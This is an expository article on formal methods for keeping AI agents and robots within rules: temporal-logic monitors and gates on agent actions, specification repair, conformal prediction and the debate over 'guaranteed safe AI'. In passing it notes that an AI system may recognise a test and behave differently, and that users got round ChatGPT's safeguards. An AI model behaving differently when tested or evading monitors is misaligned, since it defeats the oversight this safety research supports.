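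The combination did best throughout, and a small model that labelled steps for the monitor outperformed much larger models that judged the log alone. The judges didn't reliably improve even when given the correct label for every step, so they seem to struggle mostly with following the order of events. The comparison somewhat favours the monitor, because the researchers took the right answers from the same monitor with perfect labels, while the judges read the rules in English. A judge that read an ambiguous sentence differently from whoever wrote the formula would lose marks.

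A test with artificial logs avoids most of this problem. The models had to decide whether event A occurred and was followed by event B at some later step. Smaller models became less accurate once the two events were about 10 steps apart and did little better than guessing at longer distances, up to 1,000 steps. The strongest models handled this rule well but showed the same decline on a more complex formula. The models had no tools, though, and one that can write and run a short program could compute the answer as the monitor does.

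The researchers also tried to prevent violations before they happened. Their predictive monitor has the agent's model write several possible continuations and counts how many break a rule. If 4 of 10 do so within the next three steps, the estimated risk is 40%. When the risk passes a threshold, the system intervenes in one of three ways:

- It generates five candidate outputs and keeps the one with the fewest predicted violations.
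- It adds a reminder to the prompt, based on what remains of the formula.
- It lets a copy of the model choose the action, with instructions only to obey the rules.

For every combination of model and environment, at least one of the three methods reduced violations without a significant loss in task performance. The best method varied, so a developer would have to test all three. The sampled continuations used for prediction contain no new information from the environment, so if a violation depends on what the next tool call returns, the model has to guess the result. A gate with correct labels can guarantee that a rule holds, but this kind of monitor can only lower the violation rate.

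### Uncertain beliefs and several agents

ProbGuard estimates risk from past behaviour instead. It uses recorded runs to learn a Markov chain, a set of states and the probabilities of moving between them, and warns when a violation becomes likely. According to Dantas and colleagues, it warned up to 15.84 seconds before a violation in autonomous driving, without false alarms. With household agents, it cut unsafe behaviour by 65.37%, and the agents still completed 80.4% of their tasks. A related system, AgentGuard, learns a Markov decision process while the agent runs and computes probabilities from it. Both depend on future runs resembling the ones they learned from.

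Neither approach covers cases where the monitor has only uncertain information about what has already happened. A gate could use probabilities for this too. If a classifier gives a 90% probability that the customer has proved who they are, reading the record carries a 10% risk of a violation, and a gate that blocks any call with a risk above 1% would block it. This works only if the classifier is right nine times out of ten when it reports 90%. Dantas and colleagues list probabilistic specifications for agents among the open problems.

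When several agents share a job, each agent's log may contain only part of the trace. If one agent verifies customers and another reads their records, the second agent's log shows a read with no verification, and a monitor that checks only this log reports a violation. Merging the logs solves this if the clocks agree, but if the second agent's clock is two seconds slow, the read can appear to come first. Andreas Bauer and Yliès Falcone published a method in 2016 in which each component has its own monitor and the monitors exchange the parts of the formula still to be checked, so no central log is needed. The method assumes that the components run synchronously, which agents on different servers usually don't.

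Better records would make monitoring easier. Kekatos and colleagues propose twelve fields for every logged event, including who acted, the session, the time and the identifier of the approval that permitted the action. If the log entry for a read includes the identifier of the verification it relies on, a monitor can match the two without comparing timestamps.

Even complete logs don't help if the rules cover each agent separately. If refunds above $500 need approval, two agents can each refund $300 on the same order without it. The rule has to limit the total per order, and the gate has to count both refunds. Agent-C's checks on stored data also assume that no other process changes the data between the check and the action. If a second agent issues its refund after the gate has checked the total but before the first refund goes through, both calls pass.

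## When the requirements cannot all be met

A gate that blocks too many calls can leave an agent unable to finish its job. A planner given too many requirements reports that it has found no solution. This can happen for several reasons, which call for different remedies.

The requirements may contradict each other. Suppose the office robot must keep returning to the kitchen (G F kitchen), eventually settle at its charger (F G charger) and stay off the epoxy floor (G ¬epoxy). The charger isn't in the kitchen, which adds G ¬(kitchen ∧ charger). No trace satisfies all four formulas, so together they are unsatisfiable. A satisfiability solver can return a minimal conflicting subset, a group of requirements that stops conflicting if any one of them is removed. Here the subset contains every formula except G ¬epoxy, so resolving the conflict doesn't require changing that one.

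A satisfiable formula can still be unrealizable, meaning that the environment can defeat every controller. If the door between the hall and B may stay closed forever, no strategy guarantees the delivery. A synthesis tool can show this with a counterstrategy, a rule for the environment's moves that always wins. Here the rule is to keep the door closed.

The machine's own limits may also make the task impossible. An optimiser then reports that its constraints are infeasible, and solvers such as Gurobi can return an irreducibly inconsistent system (IIS), which is a minimal conflicting subset of those constraints. Choi and colleagues point out that this result applies only to the starting state in the problem; the constraints may not conflict if the machine starts a metre further on.

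Finally, a conservative model or an incomplete algorithm can miss a solution that exists, in which case changing the formula is the wrong remedy. For cases where the formula is the problem, Tumova and colleagues list several lines of research: revising it, adding assumptions about the environment, giving the robot new skills, and looking for the plan that violates the formula least.

### Half a metre short

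The corridor robot starts at 0 m and moves at most 1 m per step, so it needs all five steps to get within 0.5 m of the 5 m mark. With a deadline of four steps, the formula becomes F_[0,4](0.5 − |x − 5| ≥ 0), which cannot be satisfied because the robot can only reach 4 m, 0.5 m short of the zone.

The encoding from the section on optimisation now has 29 equations and inequalities, not counting the yes/no conditions on the variables. The IIS contains 15 of them: the starting position, four equations of motion, four forward speed limits, the near edge of the zone at each of the five steps from 0 to 4, and the requirement to arrive at one of those steps. It does not include the wall, the reverse speed limits or the far edge of the zone. So the start, the top speed, the near edge and the deadline conflict, and changing any of them can remove the conflict.

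| Change | What the robot then does |
|---|---|
| Widen the zone by 0.5 m | stops at 4 m, on time |
| Allow one more step | stops between 4.5 m and 5 m, a step late |
| Raise the top speed to 1.125 m per step | reaches 4.5 m on time, with a faster motor |
| Drop the goal | may stay where it is |

Each change makes the problem solvable, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer one. A program could pick the smallest change, but the result would depend on units, as robustness scores do. With distances in metres, it would widen the zone, because 0.5 is less than 1. In centimetres the same widening is 50, so it would extend the deadline instead.

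Which requirement to relax depends on the purpose of the trip. If the zone is a charging dock, stopping half a metre short is useless, but arriving a step late is harmless. If the robot is meeting a lift that leaves after step 4, arriving late is useless, but stopping half a metre away might be close enough for someone to take the parcel.

### Diagnosis and repair

Ghosh, Sadigh and colleagues (2016), in *Diagnosis and Repair for Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, automate the search for such changes. Their program obtains an IIS and traces its inequalities back to the basic conditions in the formula. It then gives each of those conditions a slack variable s ≥ 0, the amount by which the condition may fall short, so x₄ ≥ 4.5 becomes x₄ ≥ 4.5 − s. The solver minimises the total slack. If there is still no solution, the program looks for the next conflict and repeats. The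 equations of motion get no slack, because they describe the vehicle's physical behaviour, which changing the specification can't alter.

The program can also convert slack into a change of timing. In one example, a car starts from rest, can accelerate at up to 1 m/s², and must always drive at 0.5 m/s or more if a rival car starts at 0.5 m/s or more. The rival starts at 0.55 m/s. The car needs slack for the first three 0.2-second steps and none afterwards, so one repair is to apply the speed requirement only from 0.6 seconds on.

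The program finds another repair when the designer penalizes changes to the car's requirement more heavily than changes to the assumption about the rival. It then raises the rival's threshold from 0.5 to 0.56 m/s. The rival no longer triggers the rule, so the formula is vacuously true, and the car is as slow as before.

The smallest change can also be alarming. In a second example, two cars approach a crossing. The formula forbids them from being in a 1 m box around the crossing at the same time and requires the controlled car to accelerate at between 1.5 and 2.5 m/s². The program repaired the formula by trimming the box 26 cm on one side and 7 cm on another. Ghosh and colleagues say that the cars still don't collide and that the original box was too demanding. Letting the car accelerate at only 0.68 m/s² would have kept the whole box, but it counted as a larger change.

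Designers can protect a requirement by giving it no slack, but then other constraints have to be relaxed. In a simulated left turn, the car waited in the intersection for oncoming traffic until the light turned red. The program was not allowed to change the traffic-light rules, so it raised the acceleration limit from 1 to 11.9 and the speed limit from 1 to 2.42. If the units are metres and seconds, that acceleration is greater than that of gravity, and ordinary tyres can't deliver it. The repaired specification is feasible in the solver's model, which treats the car as a point.

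When the environment may act against the controller, the program picks a plan, searches for the disturbance that does the most damage, adds it to a list, and looks for a plan that handles the whole list. It repeats the search with each new plan. If no plan handles the whole list, the list is evidence that the specification is unrealizable. In an aircraft's power system, for example, the controller had to restore power to an essential circuit within 100 ms of a generator failure, using switches that take up to 80 ms to respond. It had to confirm that one switch was open before closing another. If both switches take the full 80 ms, the circuit is without power for 160 ms. The program suggested either assuming that the switches respond within 40 ms or allowing an outage of 160 ms. The first repair helps only if the aircraft gets faster switches.

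### Weights and rankings

When no plan can meet every requirement, the designer can state in advance which ones matter more. One way is to assign a penalty to each violation and search for the plan with the lowest total penalty. Tumova and colleagues describe this for LTL, searching the product of the map and the automaton. The delivery robot had no valid plan once the door from A to the hall locked behind it. If delivery is compulsory and each wet step carries a penalty of 1, the best plan goes from A through the wet passage to B, with a total penalty of 1.

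Weighted STL expresses priorities by attaching a weight to each part of the formula. Positive weights affect which trajectory scores best but not which trajectories satisfy the formula.

Under a strict ranking, the planner first minimises violations of the most important rule. Among the plans that achieve this minimum, it then minimises violations of the next rule, and so on. A gain on a lower rule therefore cannot make up for a loss on a higher one.

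Suppose a robot must stay at least 1 m from people and arrive on time. It can pass someone now at 0.98 m, or wait for the person to move and arrive 10 minutes late. The penalty weights are 100 per metre of missing distance and 1 per minute of delay.

| Plan | Missing distance | Delay | Weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass now | 0.02 m | none | 2 |
| Wait | none | 10 min | 10 |

With these weights the planner passes, but it waits if distance is ranked first. Raising the distance weight to 1,000 gives passing a penalty of 20, so the weighted planner waits too. It passes again if the delay is 30 minutes, because a long enough delay outweighs 2 cm at any distance weight.

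The ranking has the opposite fault. It makes the robot wait all day to avoid a 2 cm shortfall that may be smaller than the error of its distance sensor. The designer can set the planner to ignore shortfalls below, say, 5 cm, but that number is another judgement about how much distance matters. If each rule is either kept or broken, weights can reproduce the ranking. For three rules, weights of 4, 2 and 1 do so, because breaking both lower rules adds a penalty of 3, which is less than the 4 for breaking the top one.

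In 2019, Andrea Censi and colleagues proposed "rulebooks" for self-driving cars. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff write in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* that rulebooks prioritise traffic rules to help with decisions when a car must violate one to satisfy another.

### What happens when traffic law becomes a formula

Traffic law is a good test of these ideas because millions of people already mostly follow it. In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues explain that traffic rules are usually imprecise so that courts can judge cases without complete evidence. A car's software needs exact conditions, so the researchers translated nine German motorway rules into metric temporal logic, drawing on statutes, court decisions and lawyers' advice.

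Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, wrote six rules for German dual carriageways in LTL. Each has the form G(premise → conclusion), with the exceptions in the premise. For example, passing on the right is forbidden unless the car is in an acceleration lane or traffic is dense. An exception settles a conflict in advance, but only if it is written correctly. The law also allows passing on the right in built-up areas, except on motorways, so the premise must include (¬built_up ∨ motorway). Without the brackets, the usual order of operations would make "motorway" enough to satisfy the premise, and none of the exceptions would apply on a motorway.

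The law leaves some conflicts between traffic rules unresolved. Traffic on the main carriageway has the right of way, but where a lane ends, drivers in the next lane must let cars merge alternately, which is called zip merging. Esterle and colleagues found that these rules contradict each other because the law doesn't make zip merging an exception to the right of way. They formalised the zip merge and left the right-of-way rule for later work. Courts often divide the blame when such a merge ends in an accident.

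The formulas were run as monitors on recorded traffic at a German merge and a Chinese motorway merge to see how people drive. About 1% of vehicles at the German site and more than 2% at the Chinese site broke the zip-merge rule. Drivers followed the car ahead at less than the safe distance about 8% of the time in Germany and 4% in China. At both sites, roughly one lane change in four left too little room for the car behind.

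These figures depend partly on choices that the law leaves open. The researchers defined dense traffic as eight or more vehicles within 20 m. They took the minimum speed advantage for overtaking, 10 km/h, from a court ruling about trucks. They also applied German rules to Chinese drivers, who broke the speed-advantage rule much more often, possibly because their own rules or customs differ. The recordings helped expose mistakes in the predicates, and Esterle and colleagues say a violation rate close to 100% would probably mean the formula was wrong.

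The safe-distance figure also depends on reaction time. If two cars travel at 20 m/s and brake equally hard, the one behind needs a gap equal to the distance it covers before it starts braking, which is 20 m with the test's 1-second reaction time but 4 m with a 0.2-second one. Frequent violations by human drivers therefore don't show that a self-driving car would have to break the rule. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues argue that such cars could obey the rules without necessarily disturbing traffic flow, because they react faster.

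Other drivers are harder to deal with. The safe-distance formula of Esterle and colleagues applies at every moment, so a driver violates it as soon as someone else cuts in too close. This probably explains some of the recorded violations, since many lane changes left too little room. As a hard constraint, the formula would be unrealizable in such traffic, because another car can cause the controlled car to violate it. A planner that enforced it strictly would have no solution just after a cut-in, when the car urgently needs a command.

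Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues avoid this with an exception. In their version, a car that someone has cut in on has a fixed time t_c to restore the gap:

G(same_lane ∧ in_front ∧ ¬recent_cut_in → safe_distance)

Here recent_cut_in means that the car ahead began cutting in within the last t_c seconds. Someone has to choose t_c, and if it is shorter than the time the car needs to drop back with the braking it is allowed, the gap requirement is infeasible again and the planner still needs slack or a ranking to decide what to do. A limit on the car's own speed can usually stay a hard constraint, because keeping to it doesn't depend on anyone else.

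## What a proof of compliance rests on

Every proof of compliance in this field shows that all behaviours of the system satisfy the formula, given a particular model of the world, a labelling function and assumptions about the surroundings. A car can keep to its speed limit without anyone else's cooperation, but even a proof that it always will assumes that the speedometer is accurate and the brakes work. Yin and colleagues distinguish three versions of this guarantee, depending on the model.

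| Model | What follows a command | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | exactly one next state | the planned trajectory satisfies φ |
| Non-deterministic | any of several next states | every trajectory that the controlled system can produce satisfies φ |
| Stochastic | a next state with a known probability | φ holds with probability at least 1 − ε |

The delivery plan on the four-place map has the first kind of guarantee, and the strategy for the door has the second. If a system with a correct proof violates its formula, the model, the labels or the assumptions were wrong.

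### Wrong models

Compliance is easiest to prove for ordinary software. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) contrasts ordinary programs, whose correctness is defined for a fixed and known machine, with robots, whose designers know the environment only in part. But even a known machine can behave differently from its model. As Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware. In the RowHammer attack, for example, a program reads some rows of memory so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows.

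*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) describes how engineers used a verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The guarantee covered errors in the program, but it did not cover hardware faults such as a short circuit or a defective transistor, or ensure that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the failure risk to software. On those figures, removing every software fault would still leave about 40% of missions failing.

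For robots, one remedy is to model disturbances such as wind or slippery floors as unknown but bounded, and to require the formula to hold for every disturbance within the bound. Someone has to choose the bound. If it is too large, no plan exists, and if it is too small, the guarantee doesn't cover what the robot will meet. Tumova and colleagues describe a study of a small underwater vehicle in which the planner instead computes the largest disturbance under which the vehicle can still satisfy the formula. An operator can compare that limit with the day's currents before launch.

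The corridor robot, for example, must reach 4.5 m in 5 s and can drive at 1 m/s. If a slope slows it by d metres per second, it covers 5(1 − d) metres, so it succeeds as long as d is at most 0.1. This condition removes the need to guess the slope in advance, but someone still has to measure it.

More exhaustive methods usually need simpler models. Kress-Gazit, Eder and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction*, rank synthesis as the most exhaustive approach, followed by verification, monitoring and testing. Synthesis needs the coarsest model. Tests can run under the most realistic conditions but give no formal guarantee. They conclude that no single technique is enough.

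### Wrong labels

Suppose the delivery robot's camera can't see clear water on a shiny floor. The robot drives through a puddle, but its log still satisfies G ¬w. A monitor that uses the same camera will also report no violation. Finding the error takes independent evidence, such as wet wheels.

A second sensor helps if it fails for different reasons than the first. If each sensor misses one puddle in 100 and the misses are independent, the two together miss one in 10,000. If the same shiny surface causes both to miss, the second adds little.

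### People outside the assumptions

A robot drives at 0.5 m/s, needs a second to stop, and must have stopped before anyone comes within 1 m. If its designers assume that people walk at no more than 1.5 m/s, it has to start braking when someone is 1 + 0.5 + 1.5 = 3 m away. A child running at 3 m/s would then reach the robot before it stopped. If the designers assume 6 m/s instead, it has to start braking at 7.5 m, and in a busy corridor it might never move.

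Kress-Gazit and colleagues note that operators also become less cautious as they get used to a machine, for example by cutting corners and passing closer to obstacles. An assumption about their behavior that engineers checked in the first week may be false by the third month.

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring a proof's assumptions as well as the system's requirements. But if a proof assumes that nobody runs, it no longer applies by the time the monitor detects someone running. Switching the system off may also be unsafe, since a moving car still needs a driver. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore propose a backup controller that relies on weaker assumptions and can bring the system to a safe state.

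### Putting chances inside the formula

When sensors are noisy, a robot may know its distance to a person only as a probability distribution. Probabilistic STL (PrSTL), which Dorsa Sadigh and Ashish Kapoor introduced in 2016, puts the probability into the basic condition. "Stay at least 1 m away" becomes

G(P(d ≥ 1) ≥ 0.95)

Suppose the estimated distance is 1.3 m and the error follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2 m. The probability that the true distance is at least 1 m is then 93%, below the required 95%, so the condition fails. The robot can satisfy it by moving until the estimated distance is about 1.33 m, or by taking a better measurement that reduces the standard deviation to 0.18 m.

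The formula above applies the 95% requirement to each step separately, not to the whole run, so it allows a 5% chance of being too close at every step. If the errors at different steps were independent, the chance of keeping the distance for 100 steps would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Requiring 99.95% at each step guarantees at least 95% over the 100 steps, whether or not the errors are independent.

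A probability also doesn't measure how bad a violation is, so risk-based STL replaces it with a risk measure, a number that summarises the bad end of a distribution. Value at risk at the 10% level is the largest margin the robot keeps in at least 90% of runs. Conditional value at risk is the average margin over the worst 10% of runs. The table compares two routes past a person, with margins in metres relative to the 1 m limit.

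| Route | Margin in 95% of runs | Margin in the other 5% | Value at risk | Conditional value at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.3 | −0.05 | 0.3 | 0.125 |
| Right | 0.3 | −1 | 0.3 | −0.35 |

One run in 20 on the right-hand route ends in a collision. A constraint on value at risk does not account for these collisions because they occur in fewer than 10% of runs. A constraint on conditional value at risk rules out the route.

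Tumova and colleagues describe a test of risk-based STL on a simulated robot whose sensors work well in lit areas and badly in dark ones. The robot had to reach two goals while avoiding two obstacles, with a 10% value at risk for each obstacle. The planner sent the robot through the light, where it could locate itself accurately, because less uncertainty meant higher robustness, although gathering information was not a specified goal. The test shows only one optimised trajectory, so it demonstrates the behaviour but gives no failure rate. The distribution also still comes from a model of the sensor.

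### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses past errors to bound future ones, without assuming a particular distribution. Suppose a program predicts where a pedestrian will walk over the next 5 s. Engineers take 99 recorded runs that they didn't use to train the program. For each run, they note the largest distance between the predicted and actual positions at any moment. They take the 95th smallest of these 99 errors, which might be 0.6 m. The prediction for a new run will then stay within 0.6 m of the pedestrian's actual position throughout, with a probability of at least 95%.

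The argument requires only that the new run is drawn in the same way as the old ones. If all 100 errors are ranked, the new one is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It has a 95% chance of ranking 95th or lower, in which case it is no larger than the 95th smallest old error. In general, with n old runs and a permitted failure rate δ, the bound is the old error with rank (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. A 95% bound therefore needs at least 19 old runs, and a bound that fails once in a million needs at least 999,999.

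A planner can now keep the robot 1.6 m from the predicted position, so the robot stays at least 1 m from the person whenever the bound holds. The predictor can be any program, including a neural network that nobody understands. A less accurate predictor gives a larger bound, so the planner must keep the robot farther from the predicted position.

The 95% is an average over possible sets of recordings as well as new runs. With 99 recordings, about one set in 40 gives a bound so small that it holds less than 90% of the time. The 95% is also an average over people, so if 5% of pedestrians are children, the guarantee can hold even if the prediction fails for every child.

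The bound can fail when the robot's own actions change how others behave. Suppose the robot stayed 3 m away from people in the recorded runs, but the new planner uses the bound to pass at 1.6 m. At that distance, one pedestrian in four is startled and steps 0.7 m off the predicted path. The mathematics is still right, but the bound now holds in at most 75% of runs because the new runs are no longer like the recorded ones.

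Recording 99 new runs with the new planner gives a larger bound, but the larger bound makes the robot keep further away, which changes people's behaviour again. Engineers can start with a cautious planner, change it in small steps and record new runs after each one. They can also lower the guaranteed probability to allow for the change. If the new behaviour differs from the old by at most 10 percentage points in the probability of any event, the 95% bound still holds at least 85% of the time, but someone has to justify the 10-point limit.

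In 2023, Lars Lindemann and colleagues used conformal prediction in a model predictive controller and tested the controller on a simulated self-driving car at a crossing full of pedestrians. Their guarantee assumes that the car's movements don't affect how the pedestrians walk.

Plain testing has the same weakness. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a car that drives a million miles without a test driver having to intervene, which may suggest that it probably fails less than once per million miles. The evidence for that is weak, since a car that averages one failure per million miles would have a 37% chance of passing the test. With 95% confidence, zero failures in a million miles supports a limit of about three failures per million miles. Dalrymple and colleagues also warn that the result may stop applying if human drivers become more aggressive around such cars.

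### The case for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues, who include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, want to extend this kind of guarantee to AI in general. A "guaranteed safe" system, as they define it, has three components:

- A **world model** describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, including what is uncertain.
- A **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable. It can be a formula in a probabilistic temporal logic, and "safety" here has its everyday meaning, which is broader than the safety properties of temporal logic.
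- A **verifier** produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

Their main argument is that tests can't give enough confidence in systems that might cause a catastrophe. Testers may miss a failure, and a system may recognise a test and behave differently. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. They compare AI with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. Today's failure rate is below 0.4% per decade, and they credit the improvement to better theory. Outsiders can also read and dispute a written specification, and regulators or rival states can check a proof without trusting whoever produced it.

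In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark argues that deploying human-level AI without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, as selling drugs without them is. The bounds for drugs come from clinical trials, so the comparison supports a weaker requirement than proof.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up a programme to develop these ideas, initially under Dalrymple. The programme's budget is £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. The original plan was to show that AI could run systems such as power grids under mathematical guarantees, and so build support for allowing powerful AI to act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

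ARIA has since cancelled the programme's competition to fund a specialised machine-learning team. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that ordinary AI models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably soon have the needed abilities anyway. ARIA also dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications and moved the programme's main focus to cybersecurity. Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that £18 million went to tools for modelling and proof instead, and that international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely.

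These changes move the work to the area where world models are best, though ARIA attributes them to the speed of AI progress rather than to the difficulty of modelling the physical world. Ammann cites HACMS, an American military research programme whose verified software withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. No comparable demonstration yet exists for an AI system that deals with the public.

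### The critics' case

Dickson argues that a proof is about symbols, and that the most serious AI threats involve things nobody can represent accurately enough in symbols. Dalrymple and colleagues propose, among other applications, a system that decides whether a DNA sequence is safe to make. Dickson argues that predicting what a new virus would do to a person would require simulating years of activity in the body. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes of one unusually simple cell's life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Another obstacle is getting data on the starting state of whatever is being simulated. A multi-year project at Google mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

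Misinformation may be even harder to model. A chatbot's developer can't know whether a reader will post an answer online, put it in a political speech or ignore it, so it isn't clear whose mind the model should include. A genuine photograph can also mislead when someone shows it out of context.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used testing library, objects that even with a world model, someone still has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the effort asking directly what could go wrong. Verifying the AI model's parameters instead is impractical, because even a small language model has billions of them, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Hatfield-Dodds still wants formal verification as one method among several.

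### Replies, and how far they go

Some of the disagreement is about what the proposal promises. Dickson takes its supporters to be promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replies that the specification can contain probabilities and that the aim is a known limit on the failure rate. Martinez Suñe is right about the definition, but the limit still depends on the world model.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer that the world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in 1,000, this bound is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. The formula is sound, but ε is hard to estimate for a situation that has never occurred.

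Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because an attacker's model only has to be accurate along one route that works, whereas a proof has to cover every route. The attacker's model could also be a neural network that nobody can inspect, while Dalrymple and colleagues want world models that people can audit. They doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both highly accurate and interpretable.

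For people, the position paper proposes a non-deterministic model, which means listing a set of possible behaviours for each person and checking the specification against all of them. This works for the robot in the corridor, where the set can be "anyone may walk in any direction at up to 1.5 m/s". It is much harder for a chatbot. If the set includes everything a reader might do after a message, some reader could do harm after "hello", so no message would satisfy the specification. The set has to leave out some reactions, and leaving out the wrong one makes the guarantee false. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence by a co-author of the position paper, asked how anyone could construct such a set for human psychology.

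Another commenter there said that if the guarantee were real, the planned run-time monitoring would be pointless. That objection is weaker, because the guarantee holds only under certain conditions, and the monitor checks them. Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good answer to the charge that they have only moved the problem, provided people can find the errors in what is written down. Ammann expects trust to concentrate in specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proofs, and the capture-the-flag experiment showed how readily people approve a bad specification.

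### Narrow claims and general ones

Each side is often right about different claims. The position paper contains two versions of the DNA proposal. One describes machines that provably can't make certain pathogens, and the other describes a system that rejects any sequence that could contribute to pathogens, toxic chemicals or other substances harmful to health. A comment on Dickson's essay complains that it attacks an impossible version of the proposal and that the paper mentions only the first.

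| Claim | What the model must cover | Is there an agreed predicate? |
|---|---|---|
| This program has no errors of a listed kind | the processor and memory | yes |
| This machine never makes a DNA sequence on a list | the machine | yes, the list |
| This car never hits anyone in the listed scenarios | the car, the road and limits on what others do | largely, for a collision |
| This machine never makes harmful DNA | human biology and what buyers do | no |
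| This chatbot never gives harmful advice | its readers and the society they live in | no |

The first two claims concern narrow systems, and the last two are general. The car is in between, because its guarantee assumes limits on human behaviour that people sometimes exceed. AI tools that make proofs easier to produce help most with the first two claims, where the labour of proof was the main obstacle. They don't supply the missing model of biology or society. Even a narrow guarantee may not fully achieve its purpose. A buyer could order half of a listed sequence from each of two machines, much as the two agents split a refund.

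The last column raises a difficulty separate from the model. "Do no harm" is easy to write as G ¬harm, and all the difficulty lies in the labelling function. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm is a vague predicate and that people sometimes disagree about whether anyone was harmed. A measurable substitute, such as the number of complaints, may track harm until a system starts optimising the substitute. Training a neural network to recognise harm gives the formula a definite truth value, but that value depends on whose judgements the network learned from.

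Designers can sometimes avoid a predicate that is hard to define. Nobody has a formal definition of what counts as a pedestrian in a camera image, but "the car does not hit anyone" describes the whole system and doesn't need one. Designers can't do the same for advice, because whether advice was harmful depends on what people value as well as on what happened to them. Dalrymple and colleagues say that society should ideally set the acceptable risks through collective deliberation, and ARIA's programme includes research on how to combine people's conflicting preferences.
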